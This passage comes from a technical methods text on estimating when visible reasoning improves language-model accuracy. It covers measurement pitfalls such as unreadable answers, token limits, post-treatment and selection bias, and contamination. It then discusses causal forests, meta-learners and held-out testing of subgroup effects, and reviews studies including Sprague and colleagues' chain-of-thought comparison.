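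Lenient scoring can cause the opposite error. In the same project, an older scoring program sometimes replaced a wrong letter with another option, including the correct one. Its scores were 2 to 13 points higher than those from strict scoring.

These failures create a false effect when they are more common in one condition than the other. Accuracy below chance is a warning sign. Kojima and colleagues, for example, recorded 12.7 per cent on yes-or-no questions. Guessing on 200 such questions would score between 43 and 57 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so a researcher who sees a score of 35 per cent should reread the responses. Sometimes the responses will be readable but wrong, because the questions make a wrong answer look right.

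This check catches only severe failures. A model that gives readable answers to 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and gets 90 per cent of those right scores 54 per cent, which looks like guessing. Free-text answers have no chance level. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) used commonsense questions with answers such as "grateful" and "the fire grows", so a score near zero could mean either that the model's answers were wrong or that they were worded differently.

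A better safeguard is to report how often each condition produces a readable answer. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports this rate alongside accuracy, partly because reasoning may appear to do harm when the model has only failed to end with a single valid letter. Before checking the rates, Althoubi required them to differ by no more than two percentage points between the two conditions, and all ten comparisons met this limit. Bahuguna (2026) had already used a similar rule in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* and rejected a replication of his own findings because of it.

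Researchers can also calculate how far unreadable answers could distort the measured effect. If 3 per cent of reasoned responses and 10 per cent of direct ones are unreadable and count as wrong, the true effect is between 10 percentage points below the measured effect and 3 points above it.

### Too little practice in one mode

A model can answer in two modes, directly or after visible reasoning, and it may do badly in one because it had little training in it, regardless of what it writes. If the model was rarely trained to answer directly, someone comparing the modes could mistake its poor direct answers for evidence that reasoning helps.

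Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the same base model on about 80,000 examples each: one on reasoned answers only, one on direct answers only, and one on a mixture. On 500 problems from MATH, the reasoning-only version scored 86.7 per cent and the direct-only version 53.1 per cent, a difference of 34 points. The mixed version scored 86.1 per cent with thinking on and 77.4 per cent with it off, a difference of 9 points. Leakage of reasoning into the direct answers probably accounts for much of the smaller gap, because the mixed version wrote 2,971 tokens on average with thinking off, compared with 430 for the direct-only version.

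Further training can also change the direct condition. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition problems in this mode rose from 17 to 43 per cent, but its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common.

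Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested whether such gains depend on the model's existing ability to reason. They measured how training had shifted the model's internal activations towards those of its thinking mode, then reversed that shift while the model answered. This removed 42 to 79 per cent of the gain in nine trained models. The effect measured on one version of a model may therefore be much larger than the effect measured on the next, even if the benefit of reasoning has not changed.

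These experiments mainly show leakage, and a pure lack of practice is harder to demonstrate. A gain from thinking on simple recall questions would be one clue, because those questions need little reasoning. Researchers can also put a dummy trace in the reasoning block so that the model answers in its usual mode without useful reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) instead proposes giving each mode its own weights in part of the network. This reduces leakage, but the two modes being compared no longer share all their weights.

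### Token limits and unequal computation

Responses that include reasoning are longer, so they are more likely to hit a token limit before they reach an answer. This probably explains why Qwen3-4B did worse on MATH with thinking on in Lei and colleagues' test. It scored 55.3 per cent with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 69.1 per cent with thinking off and a limit of 1,024. When Wang and colleagues tested the same model in thinking mode on MATH problems, its responses averaged 4,750 tokens. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, and the larger Qwen3-8B scored higher with thinking on (95.7 per cent) than with it off (84.5 per cent).

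Truncation can also create false differences between tasks, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning. Even at Althoubi's generous limit, 9.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's thinking responses to competition problems exceeded the limit, compared with 0.2 per cent for multiple-choice exam questions. The effect of reasoning on the harder task therefore looks smaller than it is. For three small models in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, between 48 and 80 thinking responses reached the limit without an answer.

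Researchers can fix this by raising the limit until few responses reach it and reporting how many still do in each condition. If that is too expensive, it may be better not to report an effect. Bahuguna left out three reasoning models because the budget for hosted services was too small to evaluate them fairly.

A related complaint is that reasoning gets more computation than a direct answer. The extra computation is part of what switching reasoning on does, so it is a problem only if the question is whether the same computation would help as much in another form. One test is to generate several direct answers and take the most common. In Althoubi's experiment on MATH, a vote over eight responses from Qwen3-8B with thinking off used about 9,600 tokens and scored 89.4 per cent. A single response with thinking on used about 5,250 tokens and scored 94.8 per cent, so the advantage of thinking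 did not come from a larger token budget.

Voting is an imperfect comparison because it lowers accuracy whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. Bahuguna found that voting lowered accuracy on 57 per cent of GPQA-Diamond questions for one small model and 66 per cent for another. *Intention Collapse* uses a different control, which asks the model to write a long stream of consciousness about the topic without solving the problem. The researcher has to check that this text contains no reasoning.

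### Sorting questions by what the model wrote

Researchers who want to know which questions benefit from reasoning can find an effect where none exists if they sort questions by features of the reasoning itself, such as whether it contains an equation or whether the model corrects a mistake. These features are post-treatment variables, meaning that they exist only after the model has started to reason.

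Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each item correctly, with or without reasoning. When it reasons, it writes an equation in half of its runs, and only when the run is going well. Runs with an equation are correct 90 per cent of the time, and the others 10 per cent. A researcher runs each item once with reasoning and sorts the items by whether an equation appeared.

| Group | With reasoning | Without | Apparent effect |
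|---|---|---|---|
| Equation appeared | 90% | 50% | +40 points |
| No equation | 10% | 50% | −40 points |
| All items | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Reasoning has no effect on any of these identical items, yet it appears to help greatly on "equation questions" and do equal harm on the rest. This happens because the sorting puts the lucky reasoned runs in one group and the unlucky ones in the other, while the direct runs are average in both. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains that this bias can appear even in randomised trials where the treatment affects nobody.

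Some post-treatment variables exist in both conditions, such as the length of the response. Comparing responses of equal length may seem fairer, but *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves what such a comparison measures. If Y is the outcome and Z the variable created after treatment, the difference between the conditions at Z = z is

E[Y(1) | Z(1) = z] − E[Y(0) | Z(0) = z]

where E is the average and 1 and 0 stand for the conditions with and without reasoning. The two averages cover different items. A 200-token response may be typical of an easy question with thinking on and of a hard one with thinking off. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), such a comparison generally has no causal meaning unless the variable takes the same value under both conditions. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for post-treatment variables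 "almost always a bad idea".

The same fault arises when a researcher discards direct runs that contain leaked reasoning or responses that a program can't parse. It also affects a well-known analysis that splits MMLU by whether an equals sign appears, because some of those signs come from the model's responses.

Researchers can safely group questions by features of the questions themselves, including subject, answer format and any label a person assigned beforehand. They can still study equations by estimating how often each question leads the model to write one, as long as they use different runs to measure the effect. That tendency is a fixed property of the question for a given model. In the example, an equation in one run doesn't predict whether another run will succeed, so the false effects disappear.

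### Keeping only the questions answered correctly

Some researchers first run the model with reasoning and keep only the items it answers correctly. This makes sense in an experiment that damages the reasoning, since an answer that was already wrong can't show the damage. But a correct answer may be partly luck. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each item correctly, with or without reasoning, then its accuracy on the items kept will be 100 per cent with reasoning and 50 per cent without, a false gain of 50 points.

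*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* kept only items that the model answered correctly in three or more steps. This removed 14 per cent of the questions from GSM8K, 25 per cent from MMLU and 42 per cent from BIG-Bench Hard, so the remaining items represent some of the tests better than others. If answers vary from run to run, the items kept from the hardest test will include the most that the model got right by luck, and accuracy on them would fall most on a second run even if nobody altered the reasoning.

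Rerunning the same items with the reasoning unaltered shows how far accuracy falls by itself, which accounts for items the model first answered correctly by luck. The kept items are still unrepresentative, so any conclusion should be limited to questions the model can already answer. Keeping only these items also hides every case where changing the reasoning would have corrected a wrong answer.

Sometimes selection by outcome is unavoidable. Althoubi tested whether a model's wrong answers resemble each other more when it reasons, which requires at least two wrong answers to the same problem. On MATH, 25 problems met this condition for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and 117 with thinking off, so a simple comparison would use different sets of problems. Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that met the condition in both modes. Across all the tests, thinking increased the chance of two wrong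 answers matching by a median of 12.4 points, compared with 13.3 before the restriction. The difference in problems therefore doesn't explain the result, though the restricted analysis covers only problems that are hard in both modes.

### Comparing gains with baseline accuracy

Plotting each item's gain from reasoning against its accuracy without reasoning is a misleading way to test whether reasoning helps more on harder questions, because both values depend on the same direct runs. If the model does badly on an item by chance in those runs, the item gets a low baseline and a large apparent gain.

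Suppose again that every item has a success rate of 50 per cent in both conditions, with ten runs of each. An item that happens to get three direct answers right will show an average gain of 20 points, and one that gets seven right will show an average loss of 20. With p̂(1) and p̂(0) as the observed success rates, the slope of a line through the points is

Cov(p̂(1) − p̂(0), p̂(0)) / Var(p̂(0)) = −Var(p̂(0)) / Var(p̂(0)) = −1

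because the reasoned and direct runs are independent. Here Cov is the covariance and Var the variance across items. The result looks like a perfect law that harder questions benefit more, and all of it is noise.

Real items do differ in difficulty, which makes the false slope flatter. If reasoning helps every item equally, the slope is

−(sampling variance of the baseline) / (sampling variance + true variance of the baseline)

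With ten runs per item, an average baseline of 50 per cent and a true standard deviation of 20 points, the slope is −0.34. An item with a baseline 20 points lower than another would appear to gain 7 points more.

Measuring the baseline in one set of direct runs and calculating the gain from another makes the false slope average zero. Noise in the baseline still makes any real slope look flatter than it is, but more runs reduce this effect.

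A negative slope may also be real but uninteresting, since a model can't improve on an item it already gets right. Althoubi nearly published a mistake of this kind about voting (taking the most common of eight answers). Voting raised accuracy on MATH by 3.5 points in models that were not reasoning and by 1.1 points in models that were. It removed a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the models that were not reasoning had about three times as many errors to begin with. Althoubi therefore withdrew the claim that voting helped them three times as much.

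### Questions seen in training

Popular tests are widely available online, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. It can then recall answers it would otherwise have to work out, which raises accuracy in the direct condition and hides the benefit of reasoning.

Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 40 to 90 per cent on new questions, an effect of 50 points. If the model has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of a test and gets 90 per cent of those right with or without reasoning, the measured effect drops to 35 points. This bias will be largest on older and more popular tests, so two tests of the same skill could show quite different effects. The bias can also go the other way if the model has memorised worked solutions that it can reproduce only when allowed to write them out.

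Contamination is easy to miss when the model reasons. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a mathematics model that had seen GSM8K questions in training. When the model reasoned in full, it did as well on reference questions as on the contaminated ones, and the detection method did no better than chance. The method worked only when the researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.

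A researcher should therefore check the direct condition for contamination. Memorised answers won't help the model if the researcher changes the numbers in a question or writes new questions after the model's training data ends. If reasoning has a much larger effect on the new questions than on the originals, and the new questions are no harder, memorisation was probably raising the model's accuracy in the direct condition.

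## How can the kinds of question that benefit be discovered?

A researcher who suspects that reasoning helps with arithmetic can label the arithmetic questions and average their item effects. Choosing how to group questions is harder when many features might matter, or when nobody knows what number of steps separates "few" from "many". Searching the data for these features and cutoffs is legitimate, but it can also turn up differences that are due to chance.

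### Features to search over

To avoid post-treatment variables, the features must be fixed before the model answers. Good candidates are:

- the subject, such as law or chemistry
- the number of dependent steps, meaning steps that need the result of an earlier one
- whether the question needs arithmetic
- the answer format
- the question's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers
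- the model's accuracy without reasoning, measured in separate runs from those used to estimate the effect

The labels can come from a person or from another model that sees only the question. The number of steps should come from a reference solution, not from the tested model's reasoning.

Labelling errors make real differences look smaller. If half the questions need arithmetic and the labeller mislabels 20 per cent of each group, a true gap of 10 points between the groups will look like 6. An embedding needs no labeller and may capture differences that nobody thought to label, but its individual numbers have no plain meaning. A rule such as "three or more dependent steps" is easier to explain and to test elsewhere.

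### Why the best subgroup looks too good

Suppose a test covers 57 subjects, as MMLU does, and reasoning has no effect in any of them. If each subject's estimated effect has a standard error of 3 points, the subject with the highest estimate will appear to gain about 7 points and the one with the lowest will appear to lose about 7, because the highest of 57 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest averages the same distance below it. With 500 subgroups, the highest estimate would be a gain of about 9 points.

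Significance tests don't solve this by themselves. At the usual 5 per cent level, about three of the 57 subjects will look significant by chance, and there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent among the 57 tests, so a subject's estimated gain must reach 10 points to count as significant. But this also misses real effects, since a subject with a true gain of 7 points would reach that threshold only about one time in six.

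Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, describe the fear that researchers will keep searching for subgroups with extreme effects and report only those. To prevent this, clinical trials require researchers to name their subgroups in advance. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, object that this requirement wastes a lot of information. They found that 76 of 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals reported effects for at least one subgroup. Researchers can instead let an algorithm search freely in one part of the data and check what it finds in another.

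### Causal trees and forests

A regression tree sorts units into groups, called leaves, by the answers to a series of questions about their features, such as "Does it need arithmetic?" and then "Does it have more than three steps?" It normally predicts an outcome. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) adapted it to predict the effect of a treatment. In the resulting causal tree, the estimated effect in a leaf is the average outcome of its treated units minus that of its untreated units.

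The algorithm tries the available splits, keeps the one with the best score, and then repeats this inside each new group. In the simplest case, the score for a tree is

score = (1/N) Σᵢ τ̂(xᵢ)² − (2/N) Σ over leaves [S₁²/p + S₀²/(1 − p)]

where N is the number of units, τ̂(xᵢ) is the estimated effect in unit i's leaf, p is the share of treated units, and S₁² and S₀² are the variances of treated and untreated outcomes in the leaf. The first term rewards splits that separate large effects from small ones. Two equal leaves with effects of 0 and 20 points have an average squared effect of 200, while two leaves with effects of 10 have only 100. The second term penalises leaves with noisy estimates and grows as the tree adds leaves.

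Athey and Imbens call a tree honest if it uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. They show why this is needed with an algorithm that splits a group in two only when the observed difference exceeds a threshold. The algorithm is more likely to split when chance makes the difference look larger, so the differences it reports are too large on average. A fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate for the same split.

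In their simulations, 90 per cent confidence intervals from honest causal trees contained the true effect 89 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 85 per cent for trees that used the same data both to choose splits and to estimate effects. However, honesty makes the estimates less accurate, because each step gets only half the data. Trees that used all 1,000 observations for both steps had a mean squared error 7 to 24 per cent lower than honest trees that used 500 for each.

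A single tree is also unstable, since a few different observations can change its first split and everything below it. Wager and Athey's causal forest averages many honest trees:

1. Draw a random subsample and divide it in two.
2. Use one half to choose the splits of a tree.
3. Use the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf.
4. Repeat with new subsamples, and average the trees' estimates for any combination of features.

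Each unit helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others, so the forest as a whole wastes little data. Wager and Athey proved that, under certain conditions, the estimates support valid confidence intervals for the effect at a given combination of features. One condition is that the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that this excludes many real problems with many features. It probably also excludes analyses that use question embeddings as features, since these often have hundreds of dimensions.

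### The T-, X- and R-learners

Other methods turn any prediction algorithm into an estimator of conditional effects. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, compare several of these "meta-learners". The T-learner, named for its two models, predicts the outcome from the features separately for treated and untreated units and subtracts:

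τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

The two models can make different errors, and the difference then looks like an effect. Künzel and colleagues give an example with ten treated units, many untreated ones, and a treatment that adds exactly 1 to every outcome. There are enough untreated units to fit two jumps in the outcome, but only enough treated units to fit a straight line. Subtracting one model's predictions from the other's gives an estimated effect with two jumps, although the true effect is constant.

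The X-learner reduces this problem by modelling the effect directly. It starts with the same two models and uses them to predict each unit's unobserved outcome. For a treated unit, the imputed effect is its actual outcome minus the untreated model's prediction. For an untreated unit, it is the treated model's prediction minus the actual outcome. The X-learner then fits one model to the imputed effects in each group and takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions. This works especially well when one group is much larger than the other.

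No learner did best in all of Künzel and colleagues' simulations, but the choice of learner may matter little in large samples. In an experiment with about 229,000 registered voters, three learners gave similar estimates of how a letter affected turnout.

Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, proposed the R-learner. Let Yᵢ be the outcome, tᵢ be 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest, m(x) be the expected outcome for units with features x whatever their treatment, and e(x) be their probability of treatment. Then

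Yᵢ − m(xᵢ) = (tᵢ − e(xᵢ)) τ(xᵢ) + noise

The left side is how much better or worse a unit did than its features predict. The R-learner estimates m and e with any prediction method, then chooses the effect function τ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ (Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) − (tᵢ − ê(xᵢ)) τ(xᵢ) ]² + Λ(τ)

where Λ(τ) is a penalty for complicated functions. The predictions m̂(xᵢ) and ê(xᵢ) must come from models that did not see unit i, a practice called cross-fitting. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) shows that the loss, without the penalty, is a weighted regression of (Y − m̂)/(t − ê) on the features, with weights (t − ê)². Ordinary regression software can therefore fit it.

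The term e(x) matters when some kinds of unit are more likely than others to receive the treatment. Nie and Wager use data on phone calls that urged people to vote. A simple comparison suggested that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points, but the callers had reached different kinds of people at different rates. After correction for this, any effect was smaller than 1 point.

### When every question runs both ways

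These methods were built for people, each of whom either receives the treatment or doesn't. Künzel and colleagues remark that if researchers could observe individual effects, they could simply regress those effects on the features. Researchers can come close to observing individual effects with a language model, because they can run the same item many times in both conditions.

The R-learner's loss shows how much simpler the problem becomes. If every item has k runs with reasoning and k without, then e = ½. Provided m̂ is the same for all runs of an item, adding up its 2k squared terms gives

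(k/2) (τ̂ᵢ − τ(xᵢ))² + a constant

where τ̂ᵢ is the estimated item effect and the constant doesn't depend on τ. The predicted outcome m̂ has dropped out. Minimising the loss is now the same as fitting the item effects by ordinary least squares, so a plain regression or regression tree often suffices. The X-learner's main advantage also disappears, since a researcher can give both conditions the same number of runs.

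The result is also easier to check. Wager and Athey note that researchers usually can't compare a predicted effect with the true one in a test set. Here they can compare the prediction for a new question with its measured effect, though sampling noise limits how well the two can agree. If the average sampling variance is 0.046, as in the earlier example with ten runs, even perfect predictions would have a mean squared error of 0.046.

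Noise and generalizing to new questions remain difficult. For learning about kinds of question, adding items usually helps more than adding runs per item. In the same example, where the true variance of item effects was 0.04, 1,000 items with ten runs per condition give an average effect with a standard error of 0.9 points. The same total number of runs spread over 100 items gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

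Forests are still useful when many features interact. For example, reasoning might help with long calculations in physics but not in law. An ordinary random forest fitted to the item effects can find such a pattern even if nobody specifies it in advance.

Causal forests and the R-learner are needed for records of a system in use, where each question was usually answered only once, with reasoning or without. If the system reasons more often on hard questions, simply comparing the two groups of answers will make reasoning look harmful. Later causal forests correct for this by first predicting the outcome and whether the system reasoned, then subtracting these predictions from the recorded values, as *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) describes. The correction works only if the recorded features capture whatever led the system to reason, and if similar questions were sometimes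 answered with reasoning and sometimes without.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs each of 1,000 questions ten times with reasoning and ten times without. She has 40 candidate ways to split the questions, based on subject, format, arithmetic and number of steps. She puts 500 questions in a discovery half and 500 in an estimation half, keeping questions from the same template in the same half.

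In the discovery half, the split with the largest gap separates questions with at least three dependent steps from the rest. She writes this rule down before looking at the estimation half, then applies it there and to 300 questions from a dataset not used in the search.

| Questions | Gain, three or more steps | Gain, fewer steps | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery half | 21 points | 6 points | 15 points | not valid after a search |
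| Estimation half | 17 points | 7 points | 10 points | 5 to 15 points |
| New dataset | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points | −1 to 13 points |

The intervals assume that estimated item effects have a standard deviation of 30 points, and that two-fifths of the original questions and a third of the new ones have three or more steps. The gap shrinks from 15 to 10 points in the estimation half because the search selected a split whose gap chance had inflated. An interval around the 15-point gap would not account for the other 39 splits the search tried.

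The estimation half supports the rule for questions like the original ones. The result on the new dataset is inconclusive, because the interval includes both zero and the 10-point gap found earlier. More questions from that dataset would show whether the rule works there, but she needs more datasets to find out whether it works in general. If she has several, she can search for a rule in all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

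She must also not try another split in the estimation half after seeing the first result there. If the rule had failed and she had tried her second-best split, that half would have become part of the search.

### Testing whether a ranking is real

A forest or regression predicts an effect for each question instead of dividing questions into two groups. Chernozhukov and colleagues test such predictions without assuming that they are accurate. They fit the prediction S(x) on one half of the data, then hold it fixed and test how well it tracks the real effects in the other half.

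Their best linear predictor is a straight line through the effects. When each item has a measured effect, a researcher can estimate it with an ordinary regression in the held-out half:

τ̂ᵢ = β₁ + β₂ (S(xᵢ) − S̄) + error

Here S̄ is the average prediction, β₁ is the average effect, and β₂ = Cov(τ, S) / Var(S). If the predictions are perfect, β₂ is 1. If effects don't vary, or the predictions are unrelated to them, β₂ is 0. A value clearly above 0 is therefore evidence that effects differ and that the predictions capture some of the difference. Noise in the measured effects makes β₂ less precise but doesn't bias it.

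In the worked example, the predicted gains from the discovery half are 21 and 6 points for the two groups, a gap of 15 points. The measured gap in the estimation half is 10 points, so β₂ is 10/15, or 0.67, with an interval from 0.31 to 1.02. On the new dataset, β₂ is 0.4. The rule seems to rank the two groups correctly but overstates the difference between them.

A straight line can miss a large effect confined to the top tenth of questions. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore also sort the held-out units into groups by predicted effect, often fifths, and estimate the average effect in each. If effects differ between groups, observable features explain at least part of the variation, according to *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025). The measured averages need not rise steadily from the lowest group to the highest, and *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects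 Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) provides a version of the method that does not assume they do. With 500 held-out questions in five groups and the same standard deviation of 30 points, each average has a standard error of 3 points, so small reversals between neighbouring groups could easily be due to chance.

The last step compares the features of the top and bottom groups. It might show that 70 per cent of the questions in the top fifth need arithmetic, compared with 10 per cent in the bottom fifth. This describes a forest's opaque ranking in terms people can understand. The comparison doesn't show that arithmetic causes the larger effect, because arithmetic questions may also have more steps.

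The result can depend on how the data are divided, and a researcher might be tempted to keep redividing them until the result looks good. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure over many random divisions and report the median estimate. Their p-value is twice the median p-value across divisions. Each end of their confidence interval is the median of that end across divisions, and they lower the stated confidence, for example from 95 to 90 per cent, to allow for the extra uncertainty.

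### From a subgroup to a policy

A rule that picks out questions with large effects can also decide when a model should reason. If a user is willing to pay for λ points of accuracy per extra token, the model should reason about a question when

predicted gain > λ × predicted extra tokens

To score such a policy, let π(xᵢ) be 1 if it calls for reasoning on item i and 0 if it doesn't. Its accuracy on n held-out items is

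(1/n) Σᵢ [ π(xᵢ) p̂ᵢ(1) + (1 − π(xᵢ)) p̂ᵢ(0) ]

and the same formula gives its cost, with tokens in place of success rates. This is simpler than scoring a medical policy, because the outcome of either choice is known for every item.

Suppose direct answers in the worked example are right 60 per cent of the time and take 150 tokens, while answers with reasoning take 750. Using the gains from the estimation half, the policies compare as follows.

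| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 60.0% | 150 |
| Reason on a random 40% of questions | 64.4% | 390 |
| Reason on questions with three or more steps | 66.8% | 390 |
| Always reason | 71.0% | 750 |

The rule beats never reasoning by 6.8 points, but choosing questions at random, with the same amount of reasoning, would gain 4.4. Choosing them by number of steps adds the other 2.4 points. With the gains from the new dataset, it would add only 1.3. In practice, questions with more steps tend to need longer reasoning, so the random policy in such a comparison should match the rule's total tokens rather than its share of questions.

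Researchers sometimes estimate how well the best possible policy would do by taking whichever of the two conditions scored higher on each item. This overstates what any policy could achieve. If every item had a 50 per cent success rate in both conditions, taking the higher score after ten runs of each would give an apparent success rate of about 59 per cent.

Marketing researchers face the same problem when they decide which customers should see an advertisement, and they call it uplift modelling. They rank customers by predicted effect and measure the gain from treating the top ones first. "Uplift at k" is the gain in the top k per cent, the AUUC is the area under the curve of gains as k increases, and the Qini coefficient compares a similar curve with random targeting. Yang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, tested many models on simulated outcomes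 attached to 64,000 real customer records. Models that predicted the size of effects well were not always good at choosing whom to treat. A model can also put questions in the right order while getting the size of the effects wrong, for example by predicting double the true effect for every question.

### What researchers have tried with language models

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits causal trees, causal forests or these learners to the same questions answered with and without reasoning. The closest studies address different causal questions. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the average effect of single reasoning steps, and *Correlation or Causation* (2025) estimates the average effect of replacing a chain of thought with a random one. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) allows effects to differ between types of query, but its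 purpose is to decide when a model should decline to answer.

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data mining to find sets of words that are systematically more common in a model's outputs under one prompt than under another. These words come from the responses, not the questions, so they can show what a prompt changed but can't define the kinds of question that benefit.

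Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, use the most similar method. They fit a causal forest to estimate how the wording of a prompt affects a model's score on each question. They turn questions and prompts into embeddings and compress them, which for MATH leaves 40 numbers per question and 15 per prompt. Like the R-learner, they then predict both the score and the prompt's numbers from the question and subtract the predictions, an approach known as double machine learning. The forest estimates how the remaining differences between prompts affect the remaining differences in score. The method then generates new prompts for each question and keeps the one with the highest predicted gain, without running the model on each candidate.

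Chen and colleagues ran every question with every prompt, which largely rules out the problem they attribute to ordinary prediction, that it confuses good prompts with easy questions. For MATH, 185 questions and 201 prompts gave 37,185 scored answers. The forest is therefore needed mainly to generalise to new questions and prompts, and it does so only weakly. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, its ranking of effects on unseen MATH data scored 0.061, compared with 0.044 for an ordinary predictor. On tests of chart-making and data analysis, it scored 0.128 and 0.151, compared with 0.098 and 0.135. Noise in individual answers probably explains some of the disagreement, since the model ran at a temperature of 0.8.

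The chosen prompts scored 90.0 per cent on 300 MATH questions, two questions more than the best rival method, which scored 89.3 per cent. On the other tests, they led by 1.5 points on 400 questions and 3 points on 90. These results provide little evidence about reasoning itself, because the experiment had no condition without it. The baseline prompt for MATH, "Solve the following math problem", left the model free to write out its steps.

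*Think Less, Code Better*, a 2026 workshop paper by Ghoshal, Abdelhalim and colleagues, compares chain-of-thought prompting with other prompt styles on programming problems. It also presents a router that chooses among 12 styles for each problem. The router uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and adds 84 milliseconds. It did significantly better than chain of thought where chain of thought did the most harm. In seven of eight settings, however, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the best single style. The router may help someone who doesn't know which style is best, but there is little sign that choosing a style for each problem adds anything beyond that.

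Ghoshal and colleagues found the largest differences between versions of the same model. Chain of thought improved the results of a small Qwen coding model by 13.4 per cent, but worsened the results of the version trained to follow instructions by 15.2 per cent. It had no significant effect on either version of a similar DeepSeek model. A subgroup found with one model may therefore not hold for another, even on the same questions, so the search has to be repeated for each model or include the model as a feature.

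## Does reasoning help mainly with mathematics and symbols?

The best-known claim about which tasks benefit is that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and other symbolic problems. Sprague and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They sorted datasets into categories by hand, rather than using a causal forest or a similar method to find the groups, and compared accuracy with and without reasoning in each category.

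"To CoT or not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if it maps naturally onto an agreed formal system, as "12 × 4" does onto arithmetic. A CommonsenseQA question about where on a river someone could hold a cup upright to catch water is not symbolic in this sense, even though a programmer could build a physical simulation of it. Some problems fall in between. In the murder mysteries of MuSR, a set of story puzzles, the murderer is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is formal, but recognising a motive in a story takes everyday knowledge about people.

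### Published comparisons

Sprague and colleagues began with the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answers from the same model on the same dataset, providing 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one for each condition. They excluded models with special training for reasoning and methods that run the model several times per question.

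Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, accuracy rose from 45.5 per cent without reasoning to 56.9 per cent with it. Across the other eleven categories, which included translation, text classification and questions about a passage, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent.

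Researchers who propose a new way of prompting are more likely to publish comparisons in which it wins, which would inflate the gains in every category. The gains of 12 and 14 points may therefore be too high. The tiny gain in the other categories is more convincing, because this bias would have inflated it too.

Several datasets outside the three categories also showed large gains. Sprague and colleagues argue that most of them have a hidden symbolic part. For example, one BIG-Bench Hard task is about spatial navigation, but the model mainly has to count steps. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for symbolic parts after seeing the large gains. Unless someone looks equally hard for them in tasks without a gain, the link between symbols and gains will seem stronger than it is. A few of the datasets still don't fit the explanation, including one in which models state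 how confident they are.

### Fourteen models on 20 datasets

The researchers also ran their own experiments, which don't depend on what others chose to publish. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, on 20 datasets. They prompted the models to reason step by step in one condition and to answer immediately in the other. The table gives the average accuracies and the odds ratios calculated from them.

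| Category | Examples | Direct | With reasoning | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 | 3.45 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 | 1.55 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 | 1.25 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law-school admission tests | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 | 1.09 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 | 1.05 |

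The categories come in the same order on both scales, so the higher starting accuracy of the non-mathematical tests doesn't explain the ranking. The largest gains given in the paper's text are 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, both from Llama 3.1 models. The full results include larger gains of 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 for GPT-4o Mini on MATH.

This experiment largely avoids the leakage that affects thinking switches. With the direct prompt, the answer began within about the first 60 characters, which left little room to reason. With the reasoning prompt, it usually came hundreds of characters in. Unreadable answers don't explain the mathematical gains. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate of unreadable direct answers, at 12.7 per cent of questions, but it gained 66.5 points.

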